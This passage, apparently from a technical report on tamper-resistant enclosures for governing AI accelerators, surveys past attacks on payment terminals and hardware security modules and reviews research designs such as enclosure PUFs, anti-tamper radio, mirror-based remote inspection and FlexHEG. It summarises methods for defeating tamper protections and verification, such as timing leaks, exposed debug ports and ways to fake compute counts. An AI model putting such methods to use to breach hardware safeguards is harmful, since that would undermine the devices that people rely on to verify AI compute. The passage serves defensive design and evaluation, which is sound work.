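A tamper boundary has to contain every place where a secret appears unencrypted, along with the settings that control whether it is encrypted. This applies to servers as well as payment terminals. Researchers have attacked confidential computing through the wires between a server's processor and its memory.

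### The Yomani XR's maintenance port

Worldline's Yomani XR, a payment terminal common in Switzerland, locks permanently and displays a red screen if someone opens its case or drills into its circuit board. A battery keeps the tamper sensors working during power cuts. Red Hot Cyber's *Vulnerable POS* (2025) reports that a researcher found an unused debugging connector under a small flap on the back. The connector gave full administrative access to the terminal's Linux system without a password.

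The article's details suggest that the researcher controlled only part of the terminal, although its opening describes complete control. The Linux system handles networking and business logic. A separate, more secure processor runs the card reader, keypad and screen, and the researcher couldn't control it directly from Linux. An intruder could still have planted malicious software, intercepted network traffic or interfered with updates. There were no confirmed thefts of customer data, and Worldline has reportedly fixed the flaw in later software.

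The terminal's designers overlooked an opening in the outer boundary, but they had put the most sensitive functions behind a second boundary. This is a good design for any device that needs a complicated operating system, since the designers are unlikely to find every flaw in that system.

Exposed maintenance connections are a recurring problem. SRLabs, a Berlin security research company, found that it could reach the main processor's debugging interface on Germany's most widely deployed terminal without opening the case. Hackaday's *Aaron Christophel Brings DOOM To Payment Terminal* (2023) describes a SumUp terminal that erased its payment keys if someone lifted its shield. Two debugging contacts that should have been under the shield were still within reach, and a hacker used them to run a video game. Manufacturers need these connections for testing and repair, but they should disable them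 before sale or put them inside the tamper-detection boundary.

### Attacks through a module's own commands

A security module has to accept commands from outside, and its mesh can't detect malicious ones. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Clayton and Bond, 2001) describes an attack on IBM's first Level 4 card that left the enclosure untouched. To extract the keys from the card's banking software, a single insider needed one particular permission, about 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

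One person could get around the controls by combining commands that were each legitimate. The software's designers had assumed that stealing a key would take several people working together. IBM released a fix in February 2002 that separated the job of loading a key from the job of checking it.

The theft would have left no evidence on the card. Clayton and Bond explain that a thief could use one type of stolen key to calculate the PINs for tens of thousands of accounts, and that the bank would probably find out only when customers complained.

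*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's security engineering textbook (2020), describes hidden code in another security module, the Luna CA3, that let an unauthorized person approve the export of live keys. In 2019, researchers found a flaw in a SafeNet module by testing the emulator that came with its development kit. The flaw let them install software that could copy all the module's secrets. Some companies now sell firewalls to protect security modules from malicious commands.

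Using standard commands doesn't necessarily make a security module safer. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) notes that researchers had been publishing attacks on PKCS#11, a standard interface for security modules, for more than 20 years. Yet the standard's usage guide claimed that the attacks it discussed couldn't compromise keys marked as sensitive.

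The commands a module accepts can give an attacker a way through the tamper boundary, just as its cables can. A module that only has to sign a few kinds of statement can accept far fewer commands than one that serves a whole banking network, so it should be much easier to check.

### A timing leak and a shared key

Payment terminals can contain small security modules. *Shopshifting*, a 2015 hacker conference talk by Nohl, Bräunlein and Dexter, described a module used in Germany that controlled the terminal's display and keypad. It would show a message and return what the customer typed, but only if the request carried a valid eight-byte authentication code. The designers assumed that nobody could produce a valid code without the secret key.

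The module checked each code one byte at a time and stopped at the first mistake, so it took slightly longer to reject a code that was partly right. An attacker who could measure the delay would need at most 2,048 guesses, 256 for each of the eight bytes, instead of up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The team used this leak to get a valid code for a fake PIN request without opening the module, then showed that they could steal a PIN over a shop's network.

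The same code worked on other terminals because they all held the same signing key. Nohl estimated that Germany had more than 700,000 copies of the key. SRLabs' *Outdated payment protocols expose customers and merchants* (2015) points out that a code from a weak module could be used against stronger models, so buying a better module didn't protect a merchant from this attack.

Suppose breaking one device costs *C* and an attacker can gain *v* from each device whose key they know. If every device has its own key, the attack is profitable only when *v* is greater than *C*. If *N* devices share a key, it is profitable when *Nv* is greater than *C*. Even if breaking a module did cost $25,000, spreading that over 700,000 terminals would bring the cost below 4 cents each.

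SRLabs recommends giving each terminal its own key. A device that only checks signatures needs just the public key, but AI accelerators need secret keys for attestation. If they shared one, an attacker who extracted it could sign false statements for all of them. With individual keys, the attacker would have to break each accelerator separately, and overseers could reject a stolen key without affecting the other accelerators.

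### Physical breaches, and the Level 4 record

There appears to be no public report of anyone breaching a Level 4 enclosure. The best evidence that this reflects real strength is that Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758 and never worked out how to attack the hardware, though they found flaws in its banking software. Anderson thinks the best modules used in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack.

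That is encouraging, but an intelligence service that broke a module would have good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders also have little to study. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues say that detailed descriptions of real anti-tamper measures are scarce, and that descriptions of attacks on them are scarcer. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the protections in the Level 4 devices on sale. Working modules can also be hard to get. Anderson's group bought some on eBay that had erased themselves before they arrived, possibly because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C.

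Researchers have breached weaker enclosures:

- Nohl and colleagues also opened the old German terminal's security module while it was running. Its mesh covered the cap but not the joint between the cap and the circuit board. After some preparation, the work took about an hour.
- Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a live, battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270 in 2018. Anderson considers this proof that a good laboratory can attack running circuits protected by wires in resin.
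- Several Entrust nShield appliances had a tamper label that someone could remove intact, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail*. An intruder could then reach the internal components without leaving evidence. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59702* (2025) adds that an intruder with elevated privileges could falsify the record of tamper events. Neither entry mentions anyone extracting keys, and GCVE (2025) lists patched software versions.

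Anderson describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4 under the older versions of the US standard, and says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. A good record at Level 4 is therefore weak evidence that a Level 3 module is secure.

### Evaluations that vendors pay for

The PIN terminals passed their evaluations partly because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate them. Drimer and colleagues explain that this gives manufacturers an incentive to pick the cheapest and least demanding laboratory. Government agencies or card companies approve the laboratories, but as of 2009 they appeared never to have withdrawn an approval.

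The researchers told the organizations responsible about the flaws in November 2007 and asked whether they would withdraw the terminals. Most of the replies came only when the BBC was about to broadcast the attack:

- APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It wouldn't name the laboratory or release its report.
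- GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw certification under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, said that reports on certified products had to be public. But the Ingenico terminal was only "Common Criteria evaluated", not "Common Criteria certified", so GCHQ had no responsibility for it.
- VeriFone, which had acquired the Dione brand, referred the researchers to APACS, Visa and GCHQ.
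- Ingenico and Visa didn't answer the questions.

The IBM 4758's certificate was accurate but easy to misunderstand. The hardware and firmware had passed at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, but the validation did not cover the banking software that leaked the keys. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) records IBM's response that the certification was unaffected. Clayton and Bond agreed, but complained that only a very knowledgeable buyer would realize what the certificate left out. IBM's policy for the later 4765 stated clearly that the validation excluded the operating system and applications. By contrast, NIST's *Certificate #4553* for the 4769 names the PKCS#11 version of the module, so a buyer has to check the scope of each certificate.

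Banks approved the terminals and merchants bought them, but the customers who bore the losses had no say in the terminals or their evaluation. Banks routinely accused defrauded customers of negligence. Drimer and colleagues think evaluators should ideally represent users, and that a hostile laboratory is the next best option. They found that more than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe, yet theirs was the first open evaluation of any.

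They proposed paying independent researchers $10,000 for each vulnerability found in a product evaluated at one of the Common Criteria's middle levels, and $100,000 at the next level up. The body that licensed the evaluating laboratory would pay, which would give it a reason to discipline careless laboratories. The rewards would also encourage people to look for attacks that the official tests leave out.

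A company selling governed accelerators would have the same incentive to choose a lenient laboratory, but the states relying on the accelerators would be harmed if the laboratory missed a flaw. Those states should therefore choose their own evaluators and give them the software the accelerators will run and enough working specimens for destructive testing.

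## Fingerprinting a whole enclosure by its electrical or radio response

A conventional security module stores a key and guards it with a battery-powered mesh. An *enclosure PUF*, a physical unclonable function made from the protective cover itself, removes the need to store the key. Each time the module starts, it measures tiny manufacturing variations in the cover and calculates the key from them. Cutting the cover while the module is off changes those variations, so the module can no longer calculate the key.

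*Anti-tamper radio* monitors the space inside the case instead, by measuring how radio waves travel between antennas there. It raises an alarm when the pattern changes. Both methods use the whole enclosure as a fingerprint and have to work even though that fingerprint shifts slightly with temperature.

### How a cover becomes a key

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues measured 115 covers in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019). Each cover was a flexible circuit board 14 cm square and about 0.24 mm thick, of a kind that many factories can make. As in the capacitive envelope described earlier, each had two layers of 16 copper electrodes. Any two electrodes that cross form a capacitor of about 50,000 femtofarads. Rough edges and uneven etching make each capacitor differ from its neighbors by up to about 132 femtofarads, or less than 0.3%.

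The circuit again takes 128 readings, each of the difference in capacitance between a pair of electrodes. It drives the pair with opposite signals, so the capacitance they have in common cancels out.

Garb and colleagues, who analyzed the same covers in 2022, chose a method that sets up the key at the factory like this:

1. The module takes the 128 readings. Those that share a driven pair tend to shift together, so it subtracts the average of each group.
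2. It *quantizes* the readings, which means dividing the range into intervals and replacing each reading with a symbol for its interval. It also stores each reading's distance from the middle of the interval, so that it can adjust later readings by the same amount.
3. It picks a random secret and encodes it with an error-correcting code. This produces a *codeword* of 128 symbols, with enough redundancy for a decoder to recover the secret even if some symbols are wrong.
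4. It subtracts the cover's symbols from the codeword, stores the result as *helper data*, and erases its copy of the secret.

At each later start, the module measures the cover again and adds the helper data. If *C* is the codeword, *X* the cover's symbols at the factory and *X′* its symbols now, the helper data is *W* = *C* − *X*, and the module obtains

*W* + *X′* = *C* + (*X′* − *X*)

An unchanged cover gives back the exact codeword. Each changed symbol in the cover produces one wrong symbol in the codeword, which the decoder tries to correct. The module then uses the recovered secret to decrypt its other keys. Someone who copied the helper data without measuring the cover would learn very little, because they wouldn't know *X*.

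### Telling a warm cover from a drilled one

The decoder has to correct changes caused by temperature but not changes caused by a drill. The width of the intervals affects both. Immler and colleagues calculated it as

*Q* = 2(*yσ* + *d*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, *d* is the drift that the designer wants to allow for, and *y* sets the safety margin. With *y* = 3.29, noise pushes a reading out of its interval about 0.1% of the time. Across 128 readings, that would still cause at least one error in about 12% of starts, which is why the module needs error correction as well. Each extra unit of permitted drift makes the interval two units wider, and damage that leaves a reading inside its interval doesn't affect the key.

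The readings range from −10,000 to 10,000 units. Immler and colleagues allowed for 130 units of drift between −20 °C and 60 °C, so they divided the range into 40 intervals, each about 500 units wide. But the 130 units came from one representative group of 16 readings. The shifts that Garb and colleagues found at 60 °C were mostly within 700 units but reached 1,500. A shift of more than about 250 units moves a reading from the center of its interval into another one. The error correction may therefore have to fix many more errors than the original design implied.

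Immler and colleagues also drilled holes in several covers and counted how many of the 128 readings would have given a different symbol.

| Condition of the cover | Readings with a different symbol |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 |
| 0.3 mm hole near the middle of an electrode | 47 |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 |
| No hole, changes in temperature | Typically fewer than 5 |

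The effect of an unrepaired hole is easy to distinguish from that of warm weather, but the effect of a repaired one is much harder to distinguish. Eight wrong symbols correspond to about 28 bits of lost information, or roughly 200 million combinations, which a computer can search quickly. The attacker would also need the other 120 readings. Immler and colleagues doubted that anyone could get them through such a small hole, though they lacked the tools to test some more elaborate repairs.

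The module can also detect tampering by measuring each capacitor's total capacitance. All the holes, including the repaired ones, changed these measurements enough to raise an alarm. But the total capacitance isn't part of the key. An attacker who disabled the alarm would only have to overcome the wrong symbols, so the number of those the decoder corrects matters.

A decoder that can correct eight symbol errors caused by heat can also correct eight caused by a drill. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the temperature at which the factory set up the key. At that temperature there is no drift to correct, so the decoder's full capacity is available to correct the errors the attacker causes.

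### Borrowing a code from wiretapping

Garb and colleagues addressed this problem with the *wiretap channel*, a model from 1970s information theory in which a sender has a good line to the intended receiver and an eavesdropper listens on a noisier one. With a suitable code, the receiver can read the message but the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. Here, the good line is an intact cover, affected only by noise and temperature, and the noisier one is a drilled cover.

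The code transforms the 128 symbols of a message so that some become more reliable than others. It then uses each position according to who could read it:

- Positions that are unreliable even with an intact cover hold a fixed value.
- Positions that someone could read from a drilled cover hold random symbols.
- Positions that are reliable only with an intact cover hold the information that has to stay secret.

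With eight intervals, an intact cover reliably gave 102 symbols, or 306 bits. An attacker who had drilled the cover could read 22 of those symbols and make better-than-random guesses at some of the others, but would still have about 100 bits to guess. At the same reliability, finer intervals left the attacker less to guess, with 35 bits for 16 intervals and 59 bits for 32.

This improves on a code that corrects every kind of error alike, but the evidence comes from simulations that Garb and colleagues based on measured covers. They modeled the damage from drilling, and an attacker who skillfully repaired that damage would probably have fewer than 100 bits left to guess. The design also works only between 5 and 35 °C, which suits existing security modules, but a cover around an AI accelerator would probably get hotter.

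In the simulations at 20 °C, the module failed to recover its key in about one start per million with the better of two decoders. In Garb and colleagues' scheme, a failed start triggers an alarm and erasure. An operator that restarted 100,000 modules daily would lose one about every ten days. Measuring the cover again before erasure would prevent some of these losses.

### No battery, but a key in memory

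Removing the battery makes a module much easier to ship and store. Immler and colleagues say manufacturers ship battery-backed modules by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs, to prevent false alarms in transit. An enclosure PUF has no readable key while it is off, so it can be stored without maintenance. It should also age well. After repeated cycles of heat and humidity at up to 110 °C, most readings returned to within 30 units of their original values. The exceptions were in flaps that weren't fixed in place for the test.

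A battery-powered monitor also has to save energy, which limits how precisely it can measure. A battery-free module measures its cover only when it has mains power, so it can use a circuit that draws more power.

The disadvantage is that a module can't react while it is off, so an attacker can examine it for months without triggering an alarm. Immler and colleagues X-rayed a cover and could see the mesh through its copper shield, but they couldn't determine the capacitances from the images. If someone found a way to measure the capacitances without damaging the cover, they could work out the key, and the module would have no record of it.

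Once the module starts, the key is in its memory, and an attacker who reaches the memory doesn't need to reconstruct the key from the cover. The cover then has to work as a live sensor, much like an ordinary mesh. In Immler and colleagues' design, the module erases its secrets if any of these checks fails:

- No electrode has a break or a short circuit.
- Each reading stays within a fixed distance of its value at startup.
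- No reading changes too much between one measurement and the next.
- Each capacitor's total capacitance stays close to the average for the cover.

The module also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing its secrets if someone cuts the power while it is running. The limits are relative to the readings at startup, so if a module starts cold, ordinary warming uses up part of the allowed change.

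Data centers keep AI accelerators running most of the time, so an enclosure PUF would mostly work as a live sensor. Its main advantage over a battery-backed mesh would come during shipping, storage and power cuts. It could also protect the attestation key, which is ordinarily stored in memory. If the key were derived from the enclosure instead, an owner who dismantled a switched-off accelerator would destroy the key before they could read it.

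Garb and colleagues' method lets the module repeat the setup, for example after delivery. The designer of a governed accelerator would have to stop the owner from using this feature to tie the old key to a cover the owner had altered.

### Measuring the inside of a case with radio waves

A cover has to surround everything it protects, and Staat and colleagues say that covers with PUF properties can't easily be extended to a whole system. Their anti-tamper radio needs only a metal case and a few antennas. It works like this:

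1. During setup, one antenna transmits at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, and another measures the strength of the signal it receives at each. These 500 values are the reference.
2. The system keeps repeating the measurement, which takes about a quarter of a second, and averages ten at a time.
3. It calculates the distance between the latest average and the reference.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm and the computer erases its secrets.

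The waves bounce off the metal walls many times before they fade, so even a thin object can affect many of their paths. If the received signal at one frequency has amplitude *a* now and *b* in the reference, Staat and colleagues' distance for that frequency simplifies to

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²)

The overall distance is the average across all frequencies. The distance is 0 if two signals are identical, 0.0045 if one is 10% stronger, and 0.2 if one is twice as strong. Only the ratio of the amplitudes matters, so a change in a faint signal counts as much as the same percentage change in a strong one.

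Staat and colleagues used a robot to lower metal needles through small holes in the lid of a case. In an empty aluminum box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm, they detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm once the tips were 16 mm inside. Thicker and deeper needles had a larger effect. Radio-absorbing material made the needles harder to detect because the waves faded after fewer reflections, but a 0.3 mm needle inserted 45 mm was still detectable at every position.

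The radio field is weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, which is about 8 mm at 9 GHz. A 0.3 mm needle therefore had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 mm inside. This could be a serious weakness in a server, because the main circuit board usually sits close to the bottom of the case. Staat and colleagues think the board's underside would probably be poorly protected unless the server's design changed.

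### Ten days in a running server

The more realistic test used a working Dell server with fans. For ten days, Staat and colleagues cycled the processors between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C. They repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the case at 117 positions.

The server's load changed the radio pattern too. To reduce false alarms, the researchers first took 300 measurements of the untouched server under varying loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Nobody has to attack each server during this setup, so a manufacturer could automate it.

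| Equipment | Positions detected, out of 117 | Time per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network analyzer | 114–116 | 0.25 seconds |
| Commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each | 90–108 | 0.7 seconds |

These detection rates are for a threshold that produced no false alarms. They show that the method can work inside a real server, and that cheap hardware makes it somewhat less accurate but still usable.

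The 97–99% detection rate applies only to the parts of the server that the antennas covered well. It comes from 117 of the 170 positions where the researchers could insert a needle. They left out the other 53, nearly all because of poor antenna coverage. More antennas might help, but no one has tested that.

The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the ten days of measurements, whereas a manufacturer would have to choose it in advance. Even if they had chosen it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm on one server would show only, with 95% confidence, that the server averages no more than about one false alarm every three days. An operator with thousands of servers would need a far lower rate.

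All the needles were metal. Radio waves pass through many plastics with little effect, and Staat and colleagues suggest that a mostly plastic probe could be harder to detect. They left plastic probes for future work, along with the effects of temperature, humidity and knocks during shipping. The robot also used holes that were already there when the researchers recorded the reference. Drilling a new hole might disturb the radio pattern more, but many servers already have ventilation openings.

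Unlike a potted mesh, a case with anti-tamper radio can be opened for repairs. A technician then closes it and records a new reference. Someone trustworthy has to check the case for tampering first, because a reference recorded after tampering would make it look normal. Automatically updating the reference to allow for aging carries a similar risk, since an attacker might make changes slowly enough for the system to accept them.

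### Adding a reconfigurable surface

At any one frequency, the waves inside a case reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. A needle in a place where they cancel has almost no effect. Waves at other frequencies cancel in different places, so a system that uses a wide range of frequencies has fewer blind spots. However, radio regulations restrict transmissions over such a wide range.

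Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested the effect of bandwidth using 250 needle positions. The system missed none of them with 7 GHz of bandwidth, but it missed 193 (77.2%) with only 20 MHz and the rest of the setup unchanged.

They then used a *reconfigurable intelligent surface*, a panel of small, electronically switched elements that change how it reflects radio waves. Changing the panel's configuration moves the places where the waves cancel, so a needle that has no effect in one configuration may be easy to detect in another. Tuning the surface made a bandwidth of 20 MHz workable and made the system less sensitive to moving fans.

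Measuring in several configurations can make up for a narrow bandwidth. If each configuration independently missed 77.2% of positions, ten together would miss about 8%, and 20 about 0.6%. Real configurations won't be fully independent, and every extra measurement takes time and adds a chance of a false alarm.

The surface also helps against an attacker who feeds a false signal to the receiving antenna. Jamming the radio would trigger the alarm, but with a fixed setup the attacker could record the normal signal and replay it while tampering, and a good replay might go undetected. If the system keeps switching the surface unpredictably, the correct signal changes each time, so an old recording is unlikely to match.

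This defense fails if the attacker can find out the current configuration and produce the right signal quickly enough. Attackers can also use surfaces of their own. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (Kumar, Paar and Staat, 2026) describes metasurfaces as a technology that both attackers and defenders can use to change how radio waves travel.

### A room with 20 mirrors

The same idea works on the scale of a room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for checking that a state hasn't moved nuclear warheads out of storage. The test room was a steel container, 6 m long and just over 2 m wide and high, holding empty steel drums. Twenty small motorized aluminum mirrors surrounded the measuring equipment and reflected its radio waves.

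The mirrors let an inspector check the room from a distance, even though the host operates all the equipment in it:

1. The inspector visits once, installs the mirrors and antennas, and has the room sealed.
2. The inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations of angles, records the radio response to each, and keeps the list secret.
3. Later, from far away, the inspector sends the host one combination from the list as a *challenge*.
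4. The host turns the mirrors to those angles, measures the response and sends it back within an agreed time.
5. The inspector compares the answer with the recorded response. If they are close enough, the inspector accepts it and deletes that challenge from the list.

Without the mirrors, the host could record one response and replay it indefinitely. Johannes Tobisch, in the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer*, compares this to putting a photo in front of a surveillance camera.

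Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same challenge stayed much closer to each other than measurements of different challenges. Moving one drum by about 1 mm produced a detectable difference, but moving it by 7.5 mm had about as large an effect as removing it. An inspector therefore can't tell from an alarm whether an object was stolen or just bumped, and would have to visit to find out.

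### What the challenges assume

Tobisch and colleagues' protocol assumes that the host doesn't learn the inspector's list, so hidden electronics that recorded the mirror angles during the inspector's visit would defeat it. After that visit, the protocol needs neither tamper-resistant sensors nor a secure communication line, which is a major advantage where neither side trusts the other's electronics.

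Challenges also have to be frequent, or the host could disturb the room and put everything back before the next one. Tobisch and colleagues suggest an interval of about a minute. One challenge a minute for a year would use up about 526,000 entries, and recording them at 0.4 seconds each would take the inspector more than two days. The inspector can shorten the list by mixing in random challenges that aren't on it, because the host can't tell which answers the inspector can check.

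The host also mustn't be able to answer without using the real room. It can't record every possible response, since 20 mirrors with at least eight distinguishable positions each have at least 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations. Tobisch and colleagues consider it impractical to build an exact copy of the room or simulate its radio waves in time, especially if the inspector adds irregular objects such as crumpled foil.

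Machine learning is the more serious threat. The host can operate the mirrors day and night, collect responses, and train a model to predict the rest. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million responses, which wasn't enough to defeat a system with 16 or 20 mirrors. They extrapolated to estimate how much data it would take.

| Mirrors | Responses needed to predict the rest | Time to collect them |
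|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 3 million | About 2 weeks |
| 20 | About 11 million | About 8 weeks |

The test of success favored the attacker, since a model that only just passed it wouldn't fool the inspector every time. Even so, the version with 20 mirrors isn't suitable for a room that inspectors visit once a year. If the amount of data an attacker needs keeps growing with the number of mirrors at the rate these two estimates imply, 40 mirrors would protect a room for almost nine years. This is a very rough projection from two figures that are themselves extrapolations, and a better learning method would shorten that time.

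### From test rooms to AI racks

Tobisch and colleagues name data centers as a possible use. But unlike a sealed container of empty drums, a working data center has technicians who walk around, open racks and move cables, and every visit would change the radio pattern. The method would suit a locked room of switched-off accelerators much better, for example if an agreement required their owner to keep them out of use. Nothing in the room would need to move, so an inspector could treat any lasting change as a reason to visit.

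Monitoring a room also can't replace a sensor inside each server, because a system that detects someone removing a rack may miss a thin probe entering a server. The container had more than 1,300 times the volume of the box in which Staat and colleagues detected a 0.1 mm needle, and Tobisch and colleagues tested for moved drums, not inserted needles.

None of these experiments used a liquid-cooled AI rack. Water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, so coolant in plastic hoses would weaken the reflections that make the method sensitive. Bubbles, or hoses that move as the pumps change speed, could also alter the pattern. Coolant inside metal pipes should matter much less. The test with absorbing material suggests a weaker signal wouldn't necessarily prevent detection, but that material stayed still and the box contained no running computer.

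AI servers also change temperature quickly when a large job starts or stops, and they contain many more cables and high-speed connections than the server that Staat and colleagues tested. These differences might be manageable, since engineers could secure the hoses, add antennas and discard unstable frequencies. To find out, someone would have to run a loaded rack for months with the alarm threshold fixed in advance, while an independent team tried to get in with both plastic and metal probes.

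## Enclosure designs proposed for governing AI chips

The most detailed proposal for sealing AI accelerators is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*, which would check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it. Co-author David Dalrymple came up with the original concept.

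The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all the chip's data and instructions would pass through an *interlock*, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor could therefore block a forbidden computation as well as record it.

With this arrangement, outsiders don't have to trust the AI chip's proprietary design, but they do have to trust the guarantee processor, so its design would be open source. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips, or running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result.

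The design is "flexible" because the rules are software. The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough members of an agreed group had signed it, for example four out of six governments. It could also stop the AI chip from working if the owner went three months without installing an update.

### How a chip would prove a claim

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for the model's capabilities. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method that would work roughly like this:

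1. The operator restarts the accelerators to clear their memory, and each interlock sets its count to zero.
2. The guarantee processors establish which devices may communicate and exchange encryption keys.
3. During training, each interlock counts its own accelerator's operations. When it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a log of every count it knows about. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the highest count for each.
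4. When the model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate with its private key.
5. The other party checks the signature. The certificate can say just that the total was below 10²⁶, without giving the exact number or any details of the model.

The log keeps a separate count for each accelerator to avoid double counting. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. An interlock with a single running total would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log with separate counts for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 MB.

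A developer could try to cheat by feeding in the results of an earlier training run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for outside data, or making the developer wait before using it. With a three-month wait, combining ten runs of 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years.

### Where the enclosure is needed

The signature is only as good as the count behind it. Someone with access to the hardware could interfere in several ways:

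- reset the counter, or alter the signals it relies on;
- add a connection that bypasses the interlock;
- extract the private key and sign false certificates;
- read the model's weights between the interlock and the AI chip, where they aren't encrypted.

The enclosure therefore has to contain the AI chip, its memory, the interlock, the guarantee processor and all the wiring between them. Encryption protects data once it leaves the enclosure. The payment terminals described earlier failed because the customer's PIN crossed the protected boundary unencrypted.

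Petrie and Aarne think the most promising component for outside developers to adapt is the *network interface controller* (NIC), which connects a server to the rest of the data center. But the GPUs in an NVL72 rack also exchange data over NVLink, a much faster connection that leaves each tray without going through the NIC. A NIC would be a complete interlock only if the enclosure also contained the NVLink connections, or if those connections had their own interlock.

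Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the computing power of an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, compared with 0.5% for the slower connection that leads to the network. Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce the overhead.

An enclosure also can't protect against a badly written rule, a bug in the guarantee processor's software, or the theft of the keys that authorize updates. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites a US military research project as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. Such software would make the guarantee processor much harder to attack over a network, but it wouldn't protect the wires around it.

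### What the enclosure has to achieve

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full FlexHEG system. Several make the enclosure much harder to design than one for a bank's security module:

- It should work with both air and liquid cooling, without making it much harder for heat to escape.
- It should fit standard racks and connections.
- It should either allow regular maintenance or let the system keep working after some parts fail.
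- False alarms should be rare.
- It should be suitable for different types of accelerator, ideally at short notice.

The whole system also has to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate cost increases of roughly 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. In a hypothetical $5 billion data center with 100,000 accelerators, 1–2% would be $500 to $1,000 per accelerator, which would have to cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the encryption.

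They wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might use the same hardware for years afterward. This was very ambitious, since their own April 2025 roadmap suggested that deployment could take two to four years even if integration went smoothly, which meant 2027 at the earliest.

The roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, because evidence of tampering is enough for many kinds of verification. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, out of roughly 40 to 90 for all the development projects they describe. This estimate doesn't cover inventing an enclosure that could disable an accelerator before a state got inside.

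### Building it in or adding it later

A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board. Signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to alter, and if both processors are on the same piece of silicon, nobody can divert the AI chip before it gets its guarantee processor.

The drawback is the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. New chips would then need the 2.7 to 3.9 years mentioned earlier to displace older ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that started work in December 2026 would therefore finish the transition between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread deployment.

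Retrofitting would be faster and would include accelerators that companies already own. Petrie and Aarne suggest several places for the guarantee processor:

| Location | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement NIC | Sees the traffic between servers | Data-center operators already rely on their own network hardware |
| Replacement server-management module | Easy to swap and less critical to performance | Not on the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
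| Card in a spare expansion slot | May be able to read the accelerator's memory directly | An attacker may be able to fake what it reads |

A retrofitted guarantee processor is the cheapest and fastest option to install, but it is easier to separate from the accelerator, so it needs the strongest enclosure.

### Enclosures against states

FlexHEG's designers want states to be able to trust each other's devices, and Petrie and colleagues say the enclosures would need to resist even highly motivated states. But Petrie and Aarne think states can probably breach the best enclosures available today, although the public literature suggests this is very difficult.

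The proposal has become less strict about how a device must respond to tampering. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that even highly sophisticated tampering leave the device permanently inoperable. Under the 2025 version, the device must erase its secrets when it detects tampering, but disabling the chip is optional. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

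Whether a breakable enclosure is still useful depends largely on how much each additional breach costs. Petrie and Aarne say this is difficult to estimate. Suppose a state has worked out how to defeat an enclosure and wants to unlock 100,000 accelerators. At $1,000 per accelerator, the total would be $100 million, which many states could afford. At $50,000 per accelerator, it would be $5 billion, and smuggling in unprotected chips might be cheaper.

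### Thousands of locks inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that doesn't depend on an enclosure. The manufacturer would spread thousands of small *security blocks* through each AI chip, and each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block would work like this:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
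2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until it gets another license.

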